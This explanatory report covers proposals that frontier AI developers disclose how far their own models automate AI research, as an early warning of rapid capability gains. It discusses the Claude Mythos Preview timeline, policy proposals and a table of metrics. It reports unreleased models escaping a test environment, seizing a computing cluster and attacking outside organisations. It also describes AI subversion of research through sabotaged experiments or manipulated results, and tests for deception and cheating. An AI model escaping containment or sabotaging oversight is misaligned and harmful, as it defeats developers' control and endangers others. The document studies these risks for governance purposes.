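# Reporting how AI developers use their own models in AI research as an early warning of rapid capability gains

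## How AI developers use their own models before the public sees them

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They usually use their newest model internally for some time before anyone outside the company can, and the staff who use it include the people building the next model. Since 2025, several research organisations have proposed that frontier developers report how much of their research is now done by AI. They argue that these figures would show a sharp acceleration in AI progress earlier than the companies' products would.

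Internal deployment means a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not the company ever releases it. AI research automation means that AI systems take over the work of building AI from people, including coming up with ideas, writing code, running experiments and analyzing results. A company can use a model extensively while automating little or no research, for example if only its lawyers and sales staff use it.

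### From training to announcement: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's large language model Claude Mythos Preview went through most of the usual stages but never reached general release. This account comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. A system card is a document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and the safety tests the developer has run.

In pretraining, the model learned from a very large body of text from the public web, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. Anthropic then used post-training and fine-tuning to turn it into an assistant meant to behave in line with the company's written statement of Claude's values. During training, the company saved and tested "snapshots" of the unfinished model, including a version without safeguards, so it knew a good deal about the model's abilities before training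 ended.

Because those early signs pointed to a very capable model, Anthropic for the first time set aside 24 hours for an alignment review (a check for behaviour its developers did not intend) before letting staff use an early version widely. The company worried that the model might do damage while interacting with its internal computer systems. The model passed, and staff had access from 24 February 2026. In testing, Anthropic found that the model could discover and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws for which no fix yet exists) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic published the system card on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began.

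Anthropic gave access to the model only to a small number of partner organisations that maintain important software, and only for defensive security work. It later released a newer model for general use as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block work in high-risk domains, and for a few trusted partners as Claude Mythos 5, without the relevant safeguards.

The six-week interval was within the normal range. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cite the Mythos Preview case and write that developers normally use models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it to the public. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, also for IAPS, warn that internal systems may be much more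 capable than public ones, particularly in AI research, cybersecurity and biotechnology.

Safety testing accounts for some of the delay, but a developer may also have other reasons to keep a model back. Serving millions of customers takes chips that the company could otherwise use for research, and a model that is good at AI research will help rival developers as soon as they can buy access to it.

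### What AI agents do in building the next model

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a code editor and a command line, that let it carry out tasks with many steps. Much of AI research consists of such tasks. Suppose a researcher thinks a new way of filtering training data will produce a better model. Someone has to write the filter, run it over the data, train a small model on the result, fix whatever breaks, compare the small model with one trained on unfiltered data, and decide whether the gain justifies a full-scale trial.

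Agents now do a good part of AI research. *Technical primer*, published in November 2026 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, reports that agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and that in some projects AI systems also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the same division of labour at the company, where staff also decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

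This arrangement can reinforce itself. A more capable model can do more of the research that produces an even more capable successor, which then helps build the next one. The full form of this process, in which humans do none of the work, is called recursive self-improvement. The system cards and primers of 2026 describe something well short of that, since people still direct the work.

A hypothetical example shows why the loop matters for timing. Suppose a company takes twelve months to produce each new generation of models, then builds one that cuts the time to the next generation by a quarter. If every later generation achieves the same percentage cut, the next three generations take 9 months, then about 7, then about 5. The total is just under 21 months, compared with 36 at the old pace. The assumption of a constant cut is the example's weak point. If each improvement is harder to find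 than the last, or if researchers have to wait for scarce chips to run experiments, the savings shrink and the loop may never start. AISI calls the speed and extent of the process uncertain and sees reasons it could slow down as well as speed up.

Part of the concern is that safety work may not keep up. Faster research could produce abilities with military or criminal uses, such as offensive hacking, sooner and leave less time to measure them and to build and test protections. AISI adds that as AI systems do a larger share of the work, each generation shapes the next more, so an undetected fault in one model could pass to its successors.

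### What the public learns at release

Most public knowledge of frontier models comes from release-based reporting, which is disclosure triggered by or centred on making a model available outside the company. Its main product is the system card, which some developers call a model card. The Mythos Preview system card is more than 240 pages long. It covers whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, how well it hacks, how far it can do research unaided, whether it deceives or cheats, and how it scores on standard benchmarks. Developers run most of these tests themselves but bring in outsiders for some. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external groups for testing, including government organisations.

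A model that is never released can escape all of this, because its release would have triggered the process. Anthropic, for example, publishes regular Risk Reports on its models under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must publish an update if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in the last report. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, staff had been using it for six weeks, but the strongest model discussed in the most recent Risk Report was still the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did then publish a full card, which it said was its first for a model it was not making generally available.

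Outsiders also see little evidence of internal use. Once a model is public, customers, journalists and academic testers find out what it can do, whatever the developer has written. An internal model may not even have a fixed version to write about, since engineers can keep adjusting it and connecting it to other systems without the numbered releases that customers expect. Some recent laws cover internal use, as a later section describes, but they developed alongside disclosure practices designed for products.

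A system card mainly describes what a model can do in tests. It need not include much about how the company uses the model, and a model that scores well on research tasks may do very little research in practice, or a great deal. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem with the existing evidence as a whole, which consists mainly of capability benchmarks. The paper argues that these benchmarks may not reflect how far automation has gone in real workplaces, or capture consequences such as whether it speeds up capabilities more than safety research.

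The Mythos Preview card included more than benchmark results. In it, Anthropic reported that the model's gains were above the previous trend, attributed them to causes other than AI-accelerated research, and said it was less confident in its overall conclusion on automated research than it had been for any earlier model. Advocates of reporting want this kind of information, but the public received it with the announcement on 7 April, and Anthropic chose what to include.

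### Leading and lagging indicators

Economists treat applications for building permits as a leading indicator because they tend to fall before a recession, when builders expect trouble and shelve new projects. Unemployment is a lagging indicator because it often keeps rising after a recession ends, as employers wait to be sure of the recovery before they hire.

An early-warning variable is a measured quantity that changes before the event it warns of, early enough for someone to act. A river gauge a hundred metres upstream of a town doesn't qualify, because its reading rises only minutes before the town floods, too late for anyone to evacuate.

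The scores that developers publish at release lag behind any acceleration in AI research, because they describe a model whose training has finished and which builds on even earlier research. In the invented example above, an outsider who saw only releases would get the first hint of a faster cycle after nine months, when the first model to benefit came out. One early release is weak evidence, so a careful observer might wait for the second. By then, nearly sixteen months would have passed and the third release would be about five months away.

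Developers face a similar difficulty. Mythos Preview did so well on many of Anthropic's most objective tests that the company could no longer use them to distinguish it from a stronger model. That left Anthropic to look for acceleration in the performance trend, which it called "highly noisy and backward-looking", and to collect impressions from staff who used the model, which it called subjective and not necessarily reliable.

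Figures on internal use could serve as a leading indicator of rapid capability gains. A company's researchers start using a strong model before the public sees it. They hand it more of their work, and if that makes them faster, a better model follows sooner than it otherwise would have. A measure of how much work they hand over would show the change months before the better model went on sale.

An early rise in a developer's reported use of its own models could still be a false alarm about rapid capability gains. A company might hand most of its coding to agents and progress no faster, because the delay was in running experiments or deciding which ones to run. OpenAI does not expect its overall progress to rise as fast as its measures of researchers' activity, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

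### The first proposals

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, put the idea to the US government in March 2025, when the government was seeking comments on its forthcoming AI Action Plan. METR's *Response to Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025) listed four priority actions, the last of which was to measure how much the leading US developers and other critical industries automate research and rely on AI.

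METR mainly feared that automated AI research might improve systems faster than their developers could safely manage, and that a hostile state or criminal group might steal or copy an "automated AI researcher" and use it to build systems designed for harm. Its evidence was modest by later standards: the systems it had tested matched the 37th percentile of human experts on its own set of AI research tasks.

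The comment suggested one figure, the ratio of a developer's research spending on computing to its research spending on staff. If AI systems take over researchers' work, a company should spend more on running those systems for every dollar it pays in salaries. METR called this a "bellwether" for significant increases in the rate of AI research. Accountants can compute the ratio without relying on researchers' estimates of their own productivity. However, it would also rise if a company bought more chips to train bigger models while its researchers worked as before.

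METR wanted the government to give developers incentives to publish data on research automation in a form that protected privacy. It suggested that the government might ask leading developers to report directly. It also proposed adding questions to existing federal surveys, including one in which the Census Bureau already asked businesses about AI every two weeks. METR wanted frequent surveys because an annual one could miss a rapid change.

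Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) a month later, on 17 April. It described the governance of advanced systems inside the companies that build them as a "blind spot" in public debate. Unlike METR, which had started from economic measurement, Apollo started from internal deployment. It argued that developers will use the most advanced systems internally first, and that there appeared to be no rules for that stage. *AI Behind Closed Doors* described the self-reinforcing loop in which a company applies its models to its own research, and it recommended targeted transparency, under which a developer would give selected information about internal deployment to those who need it.

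Acharya and Delaney likewise urged the US government to learn more about developers' internal AI systems, mainly by expanding its own evaluations of them. Those evaluations would show officials what an unreleased model can do, while METR's proposal was meant to show how much AI research such models were already doing.

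## The case for requiring developers to report AI-driven research

By the autumn of 2026, the supporters of reporting on AI research automation included a US think tank, a university research centre and OpenAI, which would have to do some of the reporting itself. Their arguments overlap but differ in places, and some of them do not want a legal requirement. In its strongest form, the case has five premises:

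1. AI research is among the first things a frontier developer uses a new model for.
2. A gain in AI research can speed up every later gain, because the research produces the next model.
3. Reports triggered by a release arrive after this has happened, or never arrive if the company keeps the model to itself.
4. Only the developer holds the data that would show it happening.
5. Collecting and reporting the data costs little compared with being surprised.

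If all five hold, developers should report on AI research automation at regular intervals, whether or not they are about to release a model.

The claims about early use, late reports and who holds the data are empirical and fairly well supported. Whether gains in AI research feed later gains is also an empirical question, but nobody yet knows how strong the effect is. Comparing the costs requires judgment, because it means weighing a modest, fairly certain expense against a loss that may never occur.

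### Early use, late reports and private data

Some of the best evidence on early use comes from a closed-door workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held in July 2025. People from frontier developers, government, universities and civil society discussed how far the automation of AI research had gone and where it might lead. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that researchers often start working with a new model before its public release, and that each generation of models takes on tasks that people used to do. One employee of a frontier developer described using internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself.

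Developers have good reasons to apply new models to their own research first. Their staff know what a new model does well and badly, so they can choose suitable tasks, and the teams that build the model tend to adapt it to the work they know best. The workshop evidence is anecdotal, but it is consistent with OpenAI's statement in September 2026 that its researchers' use of coding agents was growing faster than its other teams' use.

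The delay before release hides more progress when research is faster. If a developer takes a year to produce each generation of models, a six-week delay, as with Claude Mythos Preview, is about a ninth of a generation. If it takes three months, six weeks is nearly half a generation. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn that this gap between internal and public models could give a leading company a large advantage over everyone else.

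Some important events involve models that nobody outside the company can use. The Institute for Progress recounts that in July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident, but the think tank says neither of the two main state laws on frontier AI would have required it to. Although this was a security failure and not a measure of research speed, it shows that serious incidents can happen before a model's release would prompt a report.

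Outsiders have few substitutes for the developer's own records. They can run benchmarks on public models, but a realistic test of high-level research work would need a company's proprietary code, datasets and records of past experiments. They can watch hiring, but a company might sideline its researchers well before its hiring changed. Toner and colleagues describe the information that companies volunteer as patchy. Companies have little incentive to spend money collecting it, some of it is sensitive, and concern for investors may influence what they share. The workshop report also classes data on internal use as a trailing indicator compared with benchmarks, since staff hand over a task only after a model can do it. The data would therefore lag behind a model's abilities, but could still arrive before the next model.

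### Whether gains in AI research compound

Early and hidden use of new models matters much less if the self-reinforcing loop between models and research is weak. People at the CSET workshop disagreed about how strong it would be, and often talked past each other because they had different models of how automation proceeds. Toner and colleagues set out four:

- In the explosion model, AI at first raises productivity by perhaps 20 percent, then takes on harder tasks until the gain is tenfold, a hundredfold and eventually a thousandfold. Progress becomes so fast that bottlenecks soon give way.
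- In the fizzle model, AI also does more and more of the work, but the research yields too little to keep the improvements compounding, and capabilities level off fairly early.
- In the Amdahl's law model, which takes its name from a rule about bottlenecks in computing, AI automates some activities, such as writing code, and the activities it cannot automate hold back the rest.
- In the expanding pie model, progress may be very fast, but it keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

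Bottlenecks limit how much AI can speed up research. If AI did 80 percent of the work on a new model instantly and people did the remaining 20 percent at their old speed, the project would take a fifth of the time. Research would go five times as fast, however much better the AI became at its share. For a hundredfold gain, people's share would have to fall to 1 percent.

Fist and colleagues looked for evidence that AI is taking over people's share of AI research. They divide this research into software engineering and "research taste", the ability to decide which experiments are worth trying. For engineering, they cite METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete, in human working time. In the figures they had, these horizons were doubling about every seven months. In November 2026, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The evidence on taste is thinner.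 In one Anthropic project on an open problem in AI safety, models that proposed and tested their own hypotheses achieved a 97 percent improvement, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time achieved 23 percent.

These results make heavy automation more plausible but don't show that it accelerates progress. Fist and colleagues found limited and conflicting evidence on whether it does. Anthropic's tests suggested a faster trend, while the independent research group Epoch AI saw no recent speedup as of August 2026. Fist and colleagues also allow that full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress.

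The case for reporting depends only on the weaker claim that gains can compound. Workshop participants differed widely on how likely an explosion was, but broadly agreed that it was possible and that this justified preparing now. Anyone who is sure that the bottlenecks will prevent compounding can reject this claim, and with it most of the argument for an early warning.

### The price of reporting and the price of surprise

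Toner and colleagues worry that AI progress could accelerate greatly in secret inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside it. Governments would then have to respond to abilities they had expected years later, if at all.

The Institute for Progress adds that if serious harm appeared without warning, the public would demand action, and a government with no plan might choose a bad policy. Its example is a proposed ban on new AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also take computing power away from every other use of AI. People who care mainly about economic growth therefore have a reason to want the figures too.

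However, a reporting requirement would take staff time to collect the data and risk exposing trade secrets. Workshop participants with government experience said that frontier developers were fairly willing to share information informally. A strict legal duty could give company lawyers more say over what is shared, and it could keep companies reporting outdated measures because a statute names them.

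The comparison can be written as a rough inequality. Reporting is worthwhile if

p × r × L + b > c

where p is the chance of a sharp acceleration in a given year, L is the loss if it catches governments unprepared, r is the share of that loss that an early warning would avert, b is the yearly value of the data even if no acceleration comes, and c is the yearly cost of reporting. Suppose a sceptic puts p at 1 percent, L at $100 billion and r at a tenth. These numbers are invented, but on them the warning is worth $100 million a year, before counting b. Someone who puts p at 20 percent gets $2 billion. Both should support a scheme that costs $50 million.

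The weakest term in the argument is r. If no government would act on the figures, or if they came too late to act on, r would be close to zero. Reporting would then be worth only b, its value for research and public understanding, even if p were very high.

### The July 2026 letter and the Institute for Progress

All of this supports some form of reporting. The case for requiring it by law also depends on companies not reporting enough voluntarily, and supporters of reporting disagree about whether that is true.

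Employees of frontier developers have described the competitive pressure that makes voluntary restraint hard. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short open letter published in late July 2026, they wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported more than 1,200 signers a day after publication, and the count later passed 1,300. The signers include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

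The letter mentions existing work to monitor model releases and asks for something beyond that, but it does not ask for reporting. Still, pacing AI research requires knowing how fast it is going, which is partly why Fist and colleagues examined the letter. They read it as making three claims: that companies are close to full automation, that automation would pose serious risks, and that an option to pace it is a good response. They found empirical support for the first, with much uncertainty. The arguments they found for the other two were mostly qualitative, but they could not rule them out.

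In their own version of pacing, the government and companies would set thresholds in advance to define which automated research activities pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move computing power and staff out of those activities and into safety research, protection against misuse, or wider use of existing AI. The plan works only if someone can tell when a company has crossed a threshold.

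Fist and colleagues do not think the evidence justifies pacing today, so they looked for measures worth taking even if the risks turn out to be small. Each measure had to target serious and irreversible harms, cost little or bring clear benefits if automation falls short of expectations, and avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, penalising cautious companies and countries, or creating a regulator that is easy to misuse. They proposed 23, from a larger budget for government testing to tighter controls on chip exports, and put transparency first.

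The think tank's first recommendation is that companies and industry bodies publish information on AI research automation, including how much of the work they delegate to AI and how their internal models compare with public ones. It presents this as a return to earlier practice. OpenAI described the design and training of its GPT-3 model in detail in 2020, and Google published how its models' abilities grew with computing power and data in 2022. This precedent is weaker than it looks because both companies published before ChatGPT set off a commercial race at the end of 2022.

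The Institute for Progress does "not recommend legal mandates" for this information. In its second recommendation it does, however, ask Congress to legislate on how companies manage the risks of automated research, what incidents they must report, how whistleblowers are protected, and what documents they must publish about how a model should behave. A company would therefore have to explain how it manages the risks of automated research, but would not have to disclose how much of that research it had automated.

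To get the automation figures themselves published, the think tank relies on employees to press their managers and on industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum to set a norm. That may work for companies that already want to publish, but it gives the public little power over a company that stops publishing just as its figures become alarming, when early warning matters most.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed the letter, welcomed the think tank's report. In issue 468 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark (2026) compared such proposals to fitting a vehicle with pedals and sensors, so that the industry could change course or slow down in a crisis. Reporting would provide information for such decisions, but not the means to carry them out.

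### OpenAI's call for a requirement

OpenAI supports a legal duty to report, which the Institute for Progress avoids. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the blueprint for federal law that OpenAI published on 2 June 2026, argues that evaluations triggered by deployment may not show governments how capabilities change over time. The law would therefore require developers to publish transparency reports and share measurements of their progress toward recursive self-improvement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that evaluates frontier models. Independent assessors would check those measurements periodically and also examine highly capable models in internal use.

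The blueprint would have companies describe how they "responsibly track progress" toward recursive self-improvement, with redactions for security and trade secrets, so a company might explain its procedure but publish no figures. In September OpenAI said more directly that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress" toward recursive self-improvement. It hoped that publication would inform public debate, encourage other companies to disclose and help the field agree on shared measurements. It still reserved the right to protect security and proprietary information.

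Three days later Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, repeated the call for binding national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He included shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement in those rules. He also wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement is not happening today, so OpenAI is asking for the measures before the event they are meant to detect.

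In the blueprint, OpenAI warned that competitive pressure among developers could grow without shared measurements and transparency, an argument the think tank did not make. A company that does not know how far its rivals have got may assume they are ahead and hurry. If all developers had to report, they would be less uncertain about each other's progress, and no company would be alone in publishing.

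OpenAI's support is useful evidence about costs, since a company that expected reporting to be ruinous would be unlikely to ask for it. It is weaker evidence that the resulting law would be good, because OpenAI would help shape the measures by which the public judged the company, and the same blueprint asks Congress to override state laws that address the same frontier risks. Legislators could require reporting without overriding those laws.

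The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), another think tank, raised a practical objection. It argued that the blueprint's list of obligations is really a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites. The obligations it had in mind include comparable transparency reports. Companies' reports can be compared only once someone has decided what to count and how, and OpenAI concedes that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement. Congress could require reports well before anyone had settled what they should contain.

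### Why people with opposite forecasts agree

In April 2025, two widely read essays gave very different accounts of the future. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, described progress that accelerates dramatically once AI automates AI research. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Members of both groups attended the CSET workshop and tried to find near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, but could not. That November they published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

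Both groups wrote that developers should have to be open about their safety measures, that governments need the capacity to track the industry, and that rapid capability gains in secret would be dangerous. They want data on AI research automation for different reasons. People who expect an explosion in capabilities want time to prepare for it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks outside the laboratory to prevent one, but they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if developers achieve recursive self-improvement, so the data would test their view. Sceptics could also use it to check what companies tell investors.

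Conditional rules make agreement easier still. A sceptic can accept a strict rule that applies only above a certain level of automation, because they expect no company to reach it. Someone who expects a company to reach that level soon can accept that the rule has no effect until then. Fist and Khan suggest that concrete thresholds could produce such compromises. The compromise lasts only while both sides trust the measure of automation that triggers the rule.

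That trust may be hard to keep, because each side can explain away data that conflicts with its view. Toner and colleagues give the example of a model that struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard. One observer sees a limit on its general intelligence, while another blames poor software tools and expects it to catch up quickly. If AI takes over more and more coding, one side sees the start of an explosion, while the other sees AI finishing the tasks easiest to specify and check. The workshop report concludes that new data may not settle the dispute and that an explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Participants still wanted better indicators, though they disagreed on whether disclosure should be mandatory.

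Some observations would still favour one model over another. The expanding-pie model would gain support if researchers kept taking on new kinds of work as AI absorbed the old ones. If people's share of the work shrank and no new work replaced what they lost, that model would look less likely, though a fizzle would remain possible.

The agreement is also less independent than it looks from the number of documents. Saif Khan helped organise or draft the CSET workshop report and was then a lead author of the Institute for Progress report, which builds on CSET's findings. The joint essay grew out of the same workshop. Its signers wanted information on capability trends, safety techniques and incidents to reach people outside the companies quickly, but they did not name a figure for how much research AI does. They wrote that they were still working together on metrics to distinguish between their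 two futures.

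## What developers would be asked to report

METR's 2025 proposal used a single ratio of computing costs to staff costs. Under later proposals, developers would report much more. The longest list is the 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), published in March 2026. They don't expect any one metric to track automation perfectly, and they want readers to combine several so that each offsets weaknesses in the others.

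Some of the metrics measure how much research AI does or how fast models improve. Many concern oversight, which means understanding and controlling the research process, for example by checking AI-written code for errors. Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between how much oversight research needs and how much it gets. The gap can widen even if people check as much as they always did, because agents produce more work to check and mistakes matter more when progress is fast.

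The 14 metrics, with some reasons why each might rise without faster progress, are as follows.

| Metric | What the company counts | What a rise would suggest | What else could raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tests | Success of AI working alone on coding, experiments and replication of papers | AI could take over more research | Test answers that leaked into training data |
| Comparison trials | Results of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | If AI alone pulls ahead, people add less | Less skilled human participants |
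| Oversight red-teaming | Share of staged sabotage attempts that the company's checks catch | Better ability to oversee AI | Easier or less realistic attempts |
| Misalignment tests | How often models deceive, cheat or sabotage in tests | More need for oversight | More provocative tests |
| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing needed for a fixed score | Faster progress | Larger training runs |
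| Staff surveys | Researchers' estimates of the time AI saves them | More productive researchers | Enthusiasm for a new tool |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a large training run | AI shapes the direction of research | Routine use of AI to draft memos |
| Researcher time | Share of working time spent on each activity | More time directing and reviewing AI means AI does more hands-on work | AI output that takes longer to check |
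| Defects in AI output | Share of sampled code and analyses with faults, and time taken to find them | Oversight is falling behind | Better fault-finding |
| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to undermine real research work | More need for oversight | More agents at work, or better detection |
| Researcher headcount and performance | Number and seniority of researchers by team, and the spread of their performance | A wider spread suggests powerful tools; for headcount, the sign of automation is a fall | Hiring of a few stars; for headcount, new funding |
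| Distribution of compute | Share of computing power spent on each activity | More internal use means AI does more research | Weak demand from customers |
| Capital share | Computing as a percentage of research spending | AI is replacing staff | Bigger training runs or dearer chips |
| Permission lists | Actions AI may take, and the human approval each one needs | More freedom for AI, and more need for oversight | Written rules that catch up with existing practice |

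Chan and colleagues recommend starting with metrics, or parts of metrics, that they consider relatively neglected. These cover 11 of the 14 metrics, leaving out oversight red-teaming, misalignment tests and compute efficiency. Some metrics are included because one part of them is neglected. For instance, companies already publish scores on research tests, but could also use them to compare safety research with capabilities research.

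Compute efficiency is the only one of the 14 that directly tracks the overall pace of progress. A report meant as an early warning should probably include it, whether or not it is neglected. Without it, readers would see that AI was doing more of the work but not whether models were improving faster.

### Spending and computing power

Capital share is a close relative of METR's ratio. The formula is

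capital share = (computing costs for research ÷ total research spending) × 100

where total spending includes staff, computing and everything else. Companies already keep these accounts for budgets and tax, so Chan and colleagues rate the metric as highly feasible.

Like METR's ratio, the capital share is easy to misread, because it can rise by the same amount whether or not agents replace staff. Suppose a company spends $4 billion a year on research computing and $1 billion on everything else, for a capital share of 80 percent. If it buys another $5 billion of computing to train a larger model, the share rises to 90 percent, although its researchers work exactly as before. If it instead halves its other costs to $500 million by replacing staff with agents that cost $500 million to run, the share also rises to 90 percent ($4.5 billion out of $5 billion).

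To separate these two cases, the company would report how much of its computing power goes to training, testing, experiments, internal inference and serving customers. Inference means running a finished model, and internal inference includes the coding and research agents that staff use. In the example, the $5 billion goes to training and the $500 million to internal inference. Comparing internal inference with customers' use helps to rule out ordinary growth, since both should rise if the company is simply getting bigger.

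Developers plan large training runs months ahead and probably track their computing use closely already, but they may lack a consistent way to label it. Chan and colleagues suggest using one automatic classifier to label jobs on the company's computing clusters and another to label the logs of its agents and chatbots.

Compute efficiency measures how much less computing a company needs to reach the same score than it did a year earlier. If it needs half as much, efficiency has doubled. Better algorithms and better data both raise the figure, whether people or AI came up with them. Some inventions also help more in larger training runs, so a company could report a bigger gain from an old idea just by training a bigger model. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times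 as efficient in training runs of 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The metric also doesn't measure the best score a company can reach, which might not improve even as lower scores take less computing to reach.

### Researchers' time, opinions and decisions

To measure how researchers spend their time, a company would install software that classifies what is on their screens. It would then publish the mean and median share of time that goes to activities such as writing code, designing experiments, directing AI systems and reviewing their output. Chan and colleagues would treat a large shift towards directing and reviewing AI as strong evidence of automation.

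Time spent on AI is weaker evidence of speed. If a researcher used to spend three hours writing a program, checking an agent's version instead saves two hours if it takes one hour and loses an hour if it takes four. Either way, the checking adds to the time spent on AI. Software that records this time would also miss thinking done away from a screen, and staff may object to it on privacy grounds.

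A cheaper method is to survey researchers about how much faster AI makes them at each type of task, how many hours a week it saves them and how far it could replace a newly hired junior colleague. Their answers would give an estimate of labour speedup, which is how many times faster staff work with AI than without it, though people may misjudge their own speed. A survey can also miss complete automation, because researchers may stop counting a task as part of their job once AI does all of it.

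For high-stakes decisions, the company would add a short questionnaire to its existing approval process. For example, whoever approved a large training run would record whether AI had proposed the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. They would also rate how crucial AI was and describe how anyone checked its work. The answers would show whether AI had moved beyond carrying out research to deciding what research to do. But they would depend on honest self-reporting, and managers may not like to admit that they followed AI's advice.

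Headcount is easy to measure but hard to interpret. If a few researchers with good AI tools can do most of the work, a company needs fewer researchers. Before that point, though, AI may make each researcher more valuable, and the company may hire more. Its headcount could keep growing until AI removes the last bottleneck that needs people. Outsiders can already roughly estimate headcount from public sources such as LinkedIn, so it is one of the few metrics that don't depend entirely on the company's own reporting.

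### Errors, subversion and permissions

An AI subversion incident occurs when an AI system tries to undermine the research it is working on, for example by sabotaging an experiment or manipulating a test result. The company would record what happened, how it found out, how much damage the attempt did or could have done, and whether the system appeared to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. The company would publish the number of incidents and their severity.

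A raw count of incidents is hard to interpret because it grows with the number of agents at work and with the quality of the monitoring, so a company that monitored its agents more closely would appear to have a worse problem. Reporting incidents per hour of agent work would adjust for the growth in agents but would still miss undetected incidents.

Defects are more common and less alarming than subversion. Companies would take random samples of AI-generated code, analyses and monitoring logs, and later check which had defects. They would report the results by severity and by how carefully a person had reviewed the work. If defects became more common under the same level of review, the work would need more checking than it was getting. Code is the easiest output to judge, since experts may disagree about whether a scientific paper has a defect.

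Permission lists record what a developer's policy allows AI agents to do, which may differ from what happens in practice. A list might show that an agent can start a small experiment freely but needs a person's approval to change the code that trains the next model. That approval could still be a formality, so Chan and colleagues pair the lists with the survey of real decisions.

### Questions about internal models

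Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose that developers report on any model that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining the systems that train them, whether or not customers can also use it. This scope, which suits an early-warning scheme well, would include a public model that a company's researchers relied on but exclude a secret model that only its lawyers used.

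They propose 15 questions in four categories:

- On capabilities, a company would explain how its internal models relate to its public ones, how far they are ahead in areas such as hacking, how they score on tests of AI research, and what share of internal inference they account for.
- On usage, it would list the tasks it gives them, say whether they usually work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and report what proportion of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews.
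- On safety mitigations, it would describe its monitoring and other safeguards, how it has tried to defeat them, and how the models score on tests for misaligned behaviour.
- On governance, it would name prohibited uses, say roughly how many staff have access and what rules they follow, and explain which model behaviour it watches for, how it would respond, and how it updates these arrangements.

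Several answers could indicate faster research, though each has another possible explanation. A growing lead over public models might mean faster progress, or only a longer wait before release. Agents that work alone for days instead of hours may be more capable, or their managers may have become less cautious. A fall in the share of changes that experts review could mean AI writes more code than people can read, or the company has stopped checking trivial edits.

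The question about internal inference needs a better definition. In their table of questions, Charnock and colleagues compare models that do privileged tasks with models that don't, but in the text they compare them with public models. A company whose researchers mainly used its public model could report a share near 100 percent using the table's definition, or near zero using the text's.

If companies find 15 questions too many, Charnock and colleagues would start with four: what behaviour they monitor for and how they would respond, how internal models' abilities differ from public ones, what safeguards are in place, and what share of pipeline changes an expert reviews. Most of these concern whether internal use is safe, and only the comparison with public models bears directly on how fast capabilities are growing. Charnock and colleagues also considered asking about the length of the tasks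 companies give their internal models, but gave this question lower priority. It may deserve higher priority for early warning, because longer tasks would show that staff were delegating larger pieces of research.

Charnock and colleagues want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of its internal models changes significantly. Apollo Research had earlier proposed a system card before each internal deployment, shared at least with the staff who would use the model and with selected government bodies. That would give earlier notice of a new model, but if models don't have fixed versions, it may be unclear when a new deployment begins. A fixed schedule avoids this problem, but the rule about significant changes partly reintroduces it because the company has to judge what is significant. Charnock and colleagues leave a precise definition to later work.

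They prefer a separate report to an extra chapter in each system card, because a chapter might cover only the work that went into the released model. They did not estimate the cost, but they expect most of it to come at the start, when a company has to compile an inventory of its internal models. After a quarter with little change, the report could be short and mostly confirm the last one.

### A common list of research tasks

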